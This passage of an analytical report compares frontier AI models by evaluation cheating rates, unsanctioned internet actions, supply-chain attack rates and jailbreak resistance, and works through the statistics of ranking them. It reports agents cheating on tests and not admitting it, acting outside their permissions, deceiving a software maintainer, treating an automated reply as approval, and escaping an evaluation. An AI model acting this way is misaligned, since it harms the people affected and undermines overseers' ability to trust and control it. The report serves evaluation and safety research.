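METR instead judged Sol's overall capability from benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

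In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored these evaluations and found none useful. A model can't pass a task like this by exploiting an automatic scorer, but human scoring takes longer and depends on the scorers' judgement.

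### Ranking models by how often they cheat

Evaluators can also report cheating as a separate measurement. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which an AI monitor read records of hacking tasks and flagged actions that were out of scope or against the rules. The Decoder gives the share of runs in which each model attempted to cheat:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
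|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If every model had 475 independent runs, the 1.5-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Sol would have a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, so those two belong in the same tier. The 6.3-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview would be about three standard errors. The table is fairly good evidence that GPT-5.4 attempts to cheat more often than Mythos Preview on these tasks, but it is not enough to rank all five models.

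The monitor could also affect the ranking. UK AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts, and a model whose cheating is harder to spot would look more honest. Asking the models doesn't solve this problem because they did not consistently admit to cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not discuss it.

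UK AISI found no clear relationship between cheating and capability. It thinks that how developers train a model probably matters more, so a capability ranking is a poor substitute for measuring cheating directly.

### Unsanctioned actions on the live internet

In July 2026, UK AISI tested seven models on simulated networks while giving them access to the live internet. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run, so the other nine affected runs must have been Mythos 5's.

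| | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Five other models combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 44 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Affected runs | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Actions per run | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Share of runs affected | 21% | 2.9% | 0% |

Models should be compared by failure rate rather than failure count, because a model with more runs has more opportunities to fail. If UK AISI had run Sol 350 times and found ten affected runs, Sol would have had more affected runs than Mythos 5, but its rate would still have been 2.9%. The actual numbers of runs were similar, so Mythos 5 has both more affected runs and a higher rate than Sol.

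The share of runs affected is a better basis for a ranking than the number of actions. Investigators have to decide where one action ends and the next begins, and a single persistent agent can add many actions to the total. Mythos 5's nine affected runs each contained at least one action, so up to nine of its 17 actions could have come from the same run. In that case, excluding that run would reduce the number of actions from 17 to eight, but the number of affected runs only from nine to eight.

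If Mythos 5 and Sol were equally likely to act this way and every run were independent, a split at least as uneven as nine affected runs to one would happen about 2% of the time. But the runs were not all independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. If only four of Mythos 5's nine affected runs had gone wrong independently, a split at least as uneven as four to one would happen by chance about 37% of the time.

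The test conditions also limit what the figures show about the models. UK AISI had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters against misuse, so the tested systems differed from the public products. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of scope. If one model received more of these prompts than another, its rate would be higher for that reason. OpenAI adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed.

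The other five models had no failures, but they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that failed as often as Sol would have a 77% chance of completing nine runs without a failure, and even one that failed as often as Mythos 5 would have a 12% chance. Ranking all five above Sol would therefore favour some of them for having had fewer runs.

### Severity and averages

The most serious sequence also involved Mythos 5. An agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and deceive the maintainer who had to approve it. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American reports that UK AISI considered this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour by an agent against a real person without specific instructions.

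Ranking models only by the harm they caused would give almost no weight to this sequence. UK AISI notes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant. A severity score should count what an agent attempted as well as what happened, since the next maintainer may be less careful.

An average can hide this kind of failure. Suppose two models each complete 1,000 runs, and evaluators give every run a safety score from 0 to 100. Model G makes a minor mistake in ten runs, which score 90 each. Model H causes a serious security breach in one run, which scores 0. All other runs score 100, so both models average 99.9.

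Both models average 99.9. If each minor mistake costs $1,000 to fix and the breach costs $10 million, G's failures cost an average of $10 per run and H's cost $10,000. The safety score doesn't reflect this difference because one breach lowers it only as much as ten minor mistakes, although the breach costs as much as 10,000.

Averaging costs instead of safety scores would put G well ahead, but H's average would depend on a single event. Another 1,000 runs might contain no breach, or two. Publishing separate rates for minor and serious failures, with a description of the worst case, would be more informative. A buyer who could not tolerate a breach could then reject H without deciding how many minor mistakes equal one breach.

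### Two opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI later built a simulation in which agents could attempt similar attacks without affecting real systems. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the results. With its cyber classifiers switched off, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other systems rely on) in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

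Both percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. If UK AISI did use 48 runs per model, the difference between Astra and Sol is about three standard errors. The difference between Sol, with three attacks, and GPT-5.5, with none, could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI found the opposite order in its own test, which also left out the safeguards it uses in its products. On difficult or impossible tasks, Sol went beyond its authorised scope in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI drew on lessons from the July incident in which its agents escaped an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, to build this test.

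Both results could be accurate, because the tests covered different situations. In UK AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra might therefore do better where a person is available to say no, though it still occasionally carried out complete attacks after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to clarify what was in scope.

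UK AISI's result is the more worrying one for a company that plans to leave agents unsupervised, and UK AISI doesn't sell the model. It says the main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. OpenAI also reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work, which is closer to how most buyers would use it. On this evidence, neither model deserves a higher overall rank for staying within its permissions.

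Astra's 29.2% is also not comparable with Mythos 5's 21% in the July incident. The simulation counted completed attacks of one kind, while the incident report counted any unsanctioned action on the live internet.

### How many runs rare failures need

Suppose one model acts outside its permission in 1% of runs and another in 3%. Evaluators often plan a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 95% confidence level. The approximate number of runs needed for each model is:

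runs = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and 7.84 reflects the chosen levels of confidence. For rates of 1% and 3%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0004, or about 764 runs per model. With 100 runs each, the safer model would have more failures than the other about 9% of the time, and the two would tie about 13% of the time.

Evaluators often have far fewer runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports a UK AISI test in which GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs and Sol never succeeded. A dozen runs can reveal a capability difference that large. But a model that acts outside its permission in 3% of runs has a 69% chance of completing 12 runs without doing so. As with FAR.AI's searches that found no jailbreaks, a clean record only puts an upper limit on the true rate.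 It takes 299 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run in that test cost $168. At that price, 764 runs would cost about $128,000 per model, not including the cost of checking the records for failures. If many of the runs repeated the same few tasks, the evaluator would need more than 764, because runs on the same task tend to go wrong in the same way.

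UK AISI has released a tool called optstop that saves money by continuing tests where uncertainty is high and stopping once an estimate is precise or stable enough. Evaluators would need to set the stopping rule carefully for rare failures, since the measured failure rate can stay at zero for a long time before the first failure appears.

Another way to save money is to test models in situations that provoke failures, such as tasks that are nearly impossible. If this raised the two rates from 1% and 3% to 10% and 30%, about 59 runs per model would be enough to tell the models apart. The saving is large, but the test would show how the models compare in those situations, and their order might be different in everyday work.

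## Putting capability and jailbreak resistance into one comparison

A buyer comparing AI models counts capability as a benefit, but someone ranking them by misuse risk counts it as a danger, because a more capable model can do more harm once its safeguards fail. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether capability should raise or lower a model's rank before combining a capability score with a jailbreak result.

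Model A from the earlier example scores 90 for capability and 50 for resistance. It is the best of the three models for a buyer who gives capability 70% of the weight. If misuse risk is capability multiplied by the share of harmful requests that get through, A is also the most dangerous, with a risk of 90 × 0.5 = 45, compared with 21 for C and 6 for B. If the developer raised A's capability to 95 without improving its safeguards, the buyer's score for A would rise by 3.5 points and its misuse risk would rise to 47.5.

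Capability leaderboards treat higher scores as better, as a buyer would, but developers assessing danger often treat them as a sign of greater risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how developers judge a new model's relative risk by comparing its capabilities with those of earlier models, so a lower score on biology tests counts in the model's favor. Concordia AI, which monitors models from 15 developers, publishes a Risk Index for four kinds of danger. Its *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that the highest index value rose over a year by 31% for hacking, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were far more capable than other models but about equally safe.

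### Five rules for combining the measures

| Rule | Formula or procedure |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w × capability + (1 − w) × resistance |
| Product | capability × chance of a jailbreak within the attacker's budget |
| Minimum standard | Remove models below a set resistance, then rank the rest by capability |
| Pareto comparison | Put one model ahead only if it is no worse on every measure and better on at least one |
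| Separate columns | Publish each measure and calculate no total |

The weighted sum and the minimum standard count capability as a benefit, while the product counts it as a danger, so a lower product is better. A Pareto comparison works either way, as long as the evaluator first decides which direction is better on each measure. When the results are shown in separate columns, readers make that decision themselves.

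The product needs a stated budget of attempts, because the chance of finding a jailbreak rises with the number of tries. Using it also means assuming that a model with a capability score of 50 is twice as dangerous as one with 25, which a capability index doesn't guarantee. An attacker may get almost no useful help from any model below a certain level and a great deal from any model above it.

### Applying the rules to four models

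FAR.AI's random search in July 2026 found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 (63 of 1,000 candidates) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (18), but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who tried 20 candidates would have a 73% chance of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok (1 − 0.937²⁰) and a 30% chance for Gemini. For Fable and Sol, the chance is at most 6%, with 95% confidence. Measuring the attacker's effort in candidates instead of dollars means the comparison doesn't depend on the developers' prices.

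On version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, Fable scored 50 and Sol scored 47. The joint leaders scored 53, so the example uses 53 as the upper limit for Gemini and Grok. That is enough to settle several of the comparisons, though exact scores would settle more.

| Model | Capability | Chance of a jailbreak within 20 candidates | Resistance (100 minus that chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 50 | At most 6% | At least 94 |
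| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 | At most 6% | At least 94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | At most 53 | 30% | 70 |
| Grok 4.5 | At most 53 | 73% | 27 |

The two columns don't describe exactly the same systems, since Fable's capability score is for a version that can fall back on another model.

If capability and jailbreak resistance are weighted equally, Fable scores at least 72 and Sol 70.5. Gemini scores at most 61.5 and Grok at most 40, so both rank lower whatever their exact capability scores. Gemini could overtake Sol only if capability had more than about 80% of the weight, and Grok only if it had more than about 92%.

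The order of Fable and Sol is less certain because their resistance scores are lower bounds. If Fable's true resistance were 94 and Sol's were 100, Sol would lead 73.5 to 72 despite being less capable.

Under the product rule, Fable's risk is at most 2.9 and Sol's is at most 2.7. Gemini's risk would be higher than both if its capability were above 10, and Grok's would be if its capability were above 4. A leading developer's main model is very unlikely to score below those thresholds. If Fable and Sol are equally hard to jailbreak, Sol is safer because it is less capable.

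A larger budget weakens these conclusions. With 1,000 candidates, an attacker would almost certainly find a jailbreak for Gemini and Grok, so their risk would about equal their capability. The chance of finding one for Fable could be as high as 95%, which would give it a risk of up to 47.5. If Gemini's capability were 45, the test could not rule out that Fable was the more dangerous model at this budget.

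Gemini and Grok fail FAR.AI's minimum standard, which leaves Fable ahead of Sol. Under a lower standard, such as a minimum resistance of 60, Gemini would pass and rank first with a capability of 53. If the minimum were 20, all four models would pass and resistance would no longer affect the order.

The Pareto comparison ranks Fable above Gemini and Grok if neither scores above 50 for capability. If one of them scored 52, it would be better than Fable on capability but worse on jailbreak resistance, so the comparison would not rank either model above the other.

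| Comparison | Equal-weight sum | Product, 20 candidates | FAR.AI's minimum standard | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable and Sol ahead of Gemini and Grok | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes | Only if Gemini and Grok are no more capable |
| Gemini ahead of Grok | Yes, unless Grok is over 43 points more capable | Yes, unless Grok's capability is under 42% of Gemini's | Both fail | Only if Gemini is at least as capable |
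| Fable ahead of Sol | Not settled | Not settled | Yes | Not settled |

Fable and Sol's lead over the other two models is therefore the most secure result. Reversing it requires giving capability nearly all the weight, setting a low minimum, or assuming a very persistent attacker. The order of Fable and Sol depends on the ranking rule and on numbers that FAR.AI's test could not measure.

A misuse ranking should also use capability in the relevant domain rather than a general index. In the CAISI results, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of one set of hacking challenges and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.4%, but Opus scored higher on software repair, 87.1% to 81.0%. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for either model. If the two are equally hard to jailbreak, GPT-5.5 is more dangerous according to the hacking test and Opus is more dangerous according to the repair test. The hacking test is more relevant to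 someone worried about cyberattacks.

### The best models to buy and the riskiest models

With real data, a Pareto comparison sometimes leaves little to decide. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 models from 2024 and 2025 with their scores on GPQA, a science test, and AgentHarm, which measures how far an agent carries out harmful tasks. A higher AgentHarm safety score means the agent completed less of the harmful work.

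For a buyer who wants high scores on both, 14 of the 18 models are out of the running because OpenAI's o3-mini beats them on both. The other four are:

| Model | GPQA | AgentHarm safety |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.2 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.7 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.3 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4 | 0.89 |

A buyer would probably choose o3-mini, since Llama 3.1 70B is far less capable and only 0.01 safer, and given the margins of error it might not be safer. Pareto comparisons don't account for the size of a difference, so a model stays on the list even when its only advantage is too small to matter.

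Concordia AI uses the same idea in reverse. A model is on its Risk Pareto Frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. Eight of these 18 models meet that definition, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Mistral Large, which has the lowest AgentHarm safety score.

So o3-mini is one of the best models to buy and one of the riskiest. The same is true of the most capable model in any such comparison, because no other model is more capable. Even a model with nearly perfect safeguards would be on the risk frontier if it were the most capable. A regulator using the frontier to find dangerous models would still need to check how safe each one is.

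### What a jailbroken model can still do

These comparisons assume that a jailbroken model is as capable as it was before. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy is lost:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

"The Jailbreak Tax" used harmless mathematics and biology questions with known answers, so nobody had to judge whether dangerous advice would work. Some jailbreaks reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, while others hardly reduced it. Attacks with similar success rates could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, so the success rate alone does not show how useful the answers are.

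Jailbreaks seem to reduce accuracy less in stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Opus lost only about 2% under the strongest attack.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. The 92% is the worst loss among several jailbreaks on older models, including Llama 3.1, while the 7.7% is an average on a much newer model. Nikolić and colleagues also found jailbreaks that caused almost no loss, and a determined attacker would look for one of those.

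Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks making their best models less capable. This is a sensible precaution, but the evidence that the losses are small is limited. The researchers all work at Anthropic and tested only its models. Their main tests were multiple-choice science questions, and performance tended to fall more on tasks that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test on an agent task, jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Jailbreaks might therefore reduce performance on a long project by much more than 7.7%.

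Including the tax gives a better measure of misuse risk:

risk = capability × (1 − jailbreak tax) × chance of a jailbreak

If more capable models lose a smaller share of their capability when jailbroken, danger grows faster than capability. Suppose one model has a capability score of 60 and loses 33.1% of it when jailbroken, while another scores 80 and loses 7.7%. The gap between them grows from 20 points to about 34 once both are jailbroken.

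The jailbreak tax is unlikely to change FAR.AI's ranking. If all three models were equally capable and Fable lost no capability when jailbroken, Grok would have to lose about 92% of its capability, and Gemini about 81%, to be no riskier than Fable's upper limit in the 20-candidate example. Timm and colleagues also think the gap in the number of jailbreaks is too large for the tax to explain.

### When a safety score also measures capability

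Adding a safety score to a capability score may count capability twice. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave dozens of models a general capability score, calculated from twelve ordinary benchmarks using the combination of results that best separated the models. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models followed the capability ranking, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

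Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks correlated with capability. MT-Bench, which tests how well models' answers match human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with general capability. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so MT-Bench followed general capability as closely as a typical capability test. A developer could therefore get a better "safety" score by training a larger model, without doing anything specific to make it safer. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

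Suppose an evaluator gives capability and safety equal weights, but half of the safety score is really capability:

0.5 × capability + 0.5 × (0.5 × capability + 0.5 × resistance) = 0.75 × capability + 0.25 × resistance

Capability now has 75% of the weight instead of 50%, although the published weights would still be 50/50. Of the three invented models, A scores 80, B scores 67.5 and C scores 75, which reverses the equal-weight order of B, C, A.

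Jailbreak test scores seem to track capability less closely than scores on many other safety tests, though this depends on the kind of attack. Ren and colleagues found that capability correlated strongly with resistance to fixed attacks but only weakly with resistance to attacks that adapt to the model. The correlation was negative for tests of knowledge useful for weapons, where a model that knows less is rated safer.

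Newer studies also find weak relationships:

| Source | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Davies | Jailbreak resistance and GPQA | Capability explains about 10% of the variation |
| Wang and colleagues | Jailbreak safety and general knowledge, 21 models | Correlation of 0.08 |
| *PropensityBench* | Avoidance of harmful actions and LMArena rating | Correlation of about 0.10 |

Davies attributes most of the improvement in resistance to developers' effort and investment, such as separate filters around a model, and very little to models becoming more capable. In *PropensityBench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more likely to take harmful actions than Claude 4 Sonnet, although both are highly rated. The evidence is still fairly thin, because with only 21 models, a measured correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.49.

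The scoring rule can also determine whether a safety benchmark tracks capability. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, which asks models to say whether records of an agent's work are safe. The share of safe records that a model recognised correlated only 0.16 with its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. The correlation rose to 0.71 when the R-Judge score also included how many unsafe records the model recognised. R-Judge's official score has another weakness, because a program that called every record unsafe would get 0.69 and beat five of the 21 models.

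### Safety benchmarks that disagree

Two safety scores can both correlate weakly with capability and still rank models differently. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models but recognised only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe, the lowest share. Wang and colleagues initially saw a trade-off between the two benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02, so the apparent trade-off was probably due to the small sample.

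*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found similar disagreement on a larger scale, across 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a common measure of bias, matched reasoning tests better than it matched other bias tests. It is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, so buyers may be mistaking a second reasoning score for evidence of fairness.

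*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) looked for the separate abilities behind eight safety benchmarks, using results from 134 models. A single ability explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. One of the three was how strictly a model refuses. Models that scored well on tests of refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on a test of answering harmless requests that look suspicious. Another ability was almost unrelated to strictness.

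An evaluator who merges these results into one safety score can therefore rank a model highly even though it refuses too much. It is better to label the column "jailbreak resistance" or "refusal of harmful requests", whichever the test measured, and to put unnecessary refusals in another column, since they are a loss of capability for someone buying a model.

### Procurement

For most buyers, the most practical rule is to set a minimum for jailbreak resistance and rank the models that meet it by capability. This rule needs no weights and works well when a model's resistance is known only as a lower bound. If the minimum is 90, Fable meets it whether its resistance is 94 or 100.

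The standard should cover failures that affect the buyer. A company choosing an accounting assistant might care a lot about agent hijacking and very little about whether a determined attacker can get help with explosives. Most of the harm from such an attack would fall on people outside the company, so it has little self-interested reason to pay more for a model that prevents one.

A government has more reason to include such harms, because it buys on the public's behalf. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests making FAR.AI's minimum standard a requirement for public-sector procurement. The requirement could push developers to improve if government contracts were valuable enough to them. If a developer gave up those contracts, however, the requirement would not protect anyone from other customers misusing its models.

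### Release thresholds

Developers' safety policies use capability in a different way. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policies set capability thresholds, which are levels at which a particular ability would pose severe risk and require new protections. A simplified version of the rule is:

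release if capability is below the threshold, or if resistance meets the required minimum

If the capability threshold is 80 and the required resistance is 70, the hypothetical model A cannot be released because it scores 90 on capability and only 50 on resistance. With the same safeguards and a capability score of 79, it could be released. Becoming more capable can therefore make a model worse off under this rule, which never happens under a buyer's weighted sum. The rule also doesn't rank two models that both pass or both fail, so it doesn't help a buyer choose between them.

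Real policies set thresholds for separate abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, and require other protections besides jailbreak resistance. Separate thresholds work better here than a general index, because a model's skill at office work should not trigger protections against weapons. But if refusals lower the capability score, a dangerous model might score below the threshold.

The rule also works only if companies follow it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed policies from twelve developers and found many commitments too vague to predict what a company would do or check whether it had done it. A company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would score 54%, three times the current median. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened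 or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as models approach danger levels, and that some now make those pledges depend on what competitors do. Published thresholds are therefore useful for comparing companies' stated plans, but are weak evidence of what companies will do under competitive pressure.

### Choosing what to inspect

A regulator with a limited testing budget could rank models by capability multiplied by the chance of a jailbreak, and start with the highest. This would prioritize models that are both useful to attackers and easy to misuse. FAR.AI similarly proposes using its standard to focus testing on the models and domains that most need scrutiny.

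The models with the highest known risk don't always need more testing. FAR.AI has already found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini, so another search would add little. It would be more useful to require the developers to fix them and then check the result. Fable and Sol are highly capable, and this test doesn't show how strong their safeguards are beyond a certain point, so a skilled team could learn more by testing them. A regulator should therefore use both the best estimate of each model's risk and the upper limit on it to decide which models to test further.

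### Do attackers move to the weakest model?

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that attackers who meet a refusal are likely to try other models, so everyone's security depends heavily on the least resistant model they can access. If this is right, the lowest resistance on a leaderboard matters much more than the average.

FAR.AI's results show how large the effect could be. If an attacker tries 20 new random candidates on each of the four models, the chance of at least one success is between 81% and 83%. Making Fable and Sol impossible to jailbreak would lower that chance by at most 2 percentage points. Raising Grok's jailbreak resistance to Fable's level would lower it to between 30% and 42%.

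The model weakest against jailbreaks also depends on the domain. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for any of the four models in biology, so its results do not identify a weakest one there. FAR.AI announced that a $58 attack on Grok worked in every domain tested, but this conflicts with the technical report by Timm and colleagues, who also found that most jailbreaks from the random search worked in only one domain. An attacker might therefore have to switch models or jailbreaks to move from one kind of harm to another.

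The argument assumes that attackers can switch easily and that the model with the weakest safeguards is capable enough for their purpose. FAR.AI offers no data on how often attackers switch, and it acknowledges that some may give up and others may attract attention by trying several services. Strong safeguards on one model still stop these attackers. Such safeguards also matter if that model can do something dangerous that the others cannot.

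Anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. CAISI judged one such model, GLM-5.2, to be about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker who needs no more ability than that could use GLM-5.2 instead of the four models in FAR.AI's test, so better safeguards on Grok would do little to stop them.

A regulator could account for this by counting only the capability that a closed model adds:

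added risk = (capability − capability of the best open-weight model) × chance of a jailbreak

Suppose two closed models score 60 and 50 on a hacking test, the best open-weight model scores 45, and both closed models are equally easy to jailbreak. The first adds three times as much risk as the second, although its score is only 20% higher. If a new open-weight model scored 55, the second closed model would add no risk and the first would add a third as much as before. The regulator would then have less reason to inspect either closed model for hacking risk, but could still have good reason to inspect them for biology risk, where the best open-weight model might be further behind.
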